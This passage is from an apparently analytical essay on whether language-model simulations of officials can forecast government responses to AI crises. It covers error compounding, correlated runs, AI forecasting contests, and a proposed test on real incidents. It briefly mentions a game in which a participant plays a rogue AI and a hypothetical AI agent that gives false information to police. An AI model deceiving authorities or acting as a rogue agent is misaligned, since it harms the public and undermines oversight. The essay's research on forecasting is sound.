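As a second illustration, suppose a crisis unfolds over eight decisions. If a simulation has a 90 percent chance of matching each decision, independently of the others, its chance of matching all eight is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. At 54 percent per decision, which was the best first-round match with student teams in the study by Solopova and colleagues, the chance is 0.54⁸, or less than 1 percent.

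Real decisions aren't independent, which can make a simulation more or less accurate. A simulation that correctly captures a government's main aim may get several decisions right together. But if it gets an early move wrong, its later decisions respond to events that never happened. The AI race experiment gives a small example of how differences build up. Pham and colleagues gave models a card showing the immediate consequences of each choice. This changed only 3 percent of first-round choices, but over whole races, 61 percent of choices were unsafe with the card and 52 percent without it. They ran only 30 races of each kind, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

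The calculation is also stricter than some forecasts require. An analyst who only wants to know whether a crisis ends in war doesn't need the simulation to get every decision right, because different sequences of decisions can lead to the same outcome. At 90 percent accuracy per decision, the simulation would still get about seven of the eight right on average.

The third illustration shows why running a simulation more often won't fix these problems. If each run's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two runs have correlation r, the variance of the average of n runs is

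σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent runs would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of different runs have a correlation of 0.3, then 1,000 runs are worth about 3.3 independent ones. Ten runs are already worth 2.7, so the other 990 add very little. The errors are correlated because every run shares the same training and prompt. Nobody knows the real correlation for a simulated cabinet, because estimating it would require many real decisions to compare with the runs.

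### Asking for the forecast directly

A forecaster can also skip the simulated officials and directly ask a model for the probability that the government will order a shutdown within a week. Models have become very good at this kind of forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

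The best individual human forecasters still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. A team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals, presumably because it included many weak bots.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with people who have exceptional forecasting records. But on some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. In an unprecedented AI crisis, forecasters may have no well-informed market price to start from.

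The bots didn't succeed by imitating anyone, so these results don't validate simulated leaders. Two typical questions in *FutureEval Spring Results* were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. A forecaster can answer the second from news reports and the time other companies took to file, without reproducing how OpenAI's executives think. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who has worked with an AI forecasting company, writes that forecasting agents are no longer "just roleplaying" but reason through questions like a skilled human forecaster.

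The difference remains even if the same model does both jobs. When forecasting directly, it can conclude that governments rarely order shutdowns and give a probability of 4 percent. When playing a president, it has to either order a shutdown or not. A forecasting contest doesn't test whether those choices would vary across repeated runs the way real decisions do.

Direct forecasts of AI crises deserve caution too, because the forecasting contests mostly cover ordinary events that resolve within months. But direct forecasting has a record of success that simulated leaders lack, so an analyst who needs a probability should start there. To find out whether simulations add anything, she could then show the forecasting model a set of simulated cabinet discussions and check, over many questions, whether its scores improve.

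### Simulation as a source of scenarios

Simulation is more useful for finding events to plan for, since even an unlikely event can reveal a gap in a plan. In simulations of the Robot Insurgency crisis, a power company might refuse a shutdown order because hospitals need the power, or a minister might blame the wrong country on television. Experts can judge whether such events are possible even if nobody can say how probable they are.

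*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* uses repeated runs of its system, Snow Globe, to explore the range of possible outcomes, and cautions against relying on the raw probabilities. It reports that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make the model that moderates the game introduce events no player had planned. An analyst could do the same by collecting every distinct outcome and ignoring how often each one appeared.

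Models could also play the AI in exercises where people play the officials. *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a game based on AI 2027, a forecast in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The writer had to play a rogue AI. A language model would at least be an example of the technology, although the organisers would still have to choose its goal. In Wolfe's Arctic game, a model played Russia while people made NATO's decisions, so this arrangement is practical. Organisers would also still be studying decisions made by people.

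Simulated scenarios may repeat what planners already assume. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, discusses a report by the news site Axios that AI companies are rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophic cyberattack. Lawson argues that for thirty years American debates on cybersecurity have treated catastrophe as inevitable and assumed that the public will panic. A model trained on those debates will probably generate scenarios in which the public panics too. Organisers of such rehearsals should also ask for some scenarios in which people stay calm and help one another, and check whether their plans would interfere.

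### A test on real incidents

Researchers could use real AI incidents to test whether simulated officials have any predictive value. They would first fix the model, the prompt, the countries and a list of possible official responses, such as opening a formal investigation or suspending the AI system within 30 days. They would also write a rule for which incidents count and have someone outside the project apply it, so that nobody could leave out inconvenient cases.

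The researchers would then register predictions for types of incident that have not happened yet, such as the probability that a government opens an investigation if an AI agent gives false information to the police. When such an incident became public, they would add its details to the fixed prompt and record a second prediction before officials responded. Comparing the two would show whether the details improve the simulation's predictions. The forecast period should start with the first public report, because developers may disclose an incident long after it happened.

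Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a precedent for keeping such a record. It publishes forecasts by experts, the Metaculus community and three AI forecasting companies, and tracks what happened afterwards. A test of simulated officials would also need forecasts from human experts, ideally people who have worked in the governments in question. It should include a direct forecast from the same model and two simple baselines, one that always predicts the most common past response and another that assigns each response a probability equal to its past frequency.

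The second baseline may be hard to beat. Suppose governments investigate 20 percent of incidents. A forecast of 20 percent every time has an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A simulation that always forecasts 5 percent would do worse, scoring about 0.18, even though it is right that most incidents won't be investigated. To beat the baseline, a simulation has to give higher probabilities to the incidents that governments go on to investigate than to the rest.

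A few incidents wouldn't settle the matter. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the forecasting company's own team with prices on the prediction market Polymarket in 16 races. The team's average Brier score was 0.086 and the market's was 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130, so that one result would change each score by more than the original gap of 0.015 between them.

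The number of incidents a test needs depends on how large and how consistent the simulation's advantage is. If it beats a baseline by 0.03 on average, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across incidents, an 80 percent chance of detecting the advantage at the usual 5 percent threshold requires

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.03)² ≈ 196 incidents

Governments watch one another and face the same facts, so ten governments' responses to the same incident wouldn't count as ten independent cases. To gather enough independent cases, the test would have to run for years or include many minor incidents.

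A simulation that passed this test on minor incidents could still fail in a catastrophe, because a government that ignores a false tip to the police might act very differently after 26 deaths. But if a simulation can't forecast even minor incidents more accurately than past frequencies do, a government has no good reason to trust the simulation's probabilities in a major one.
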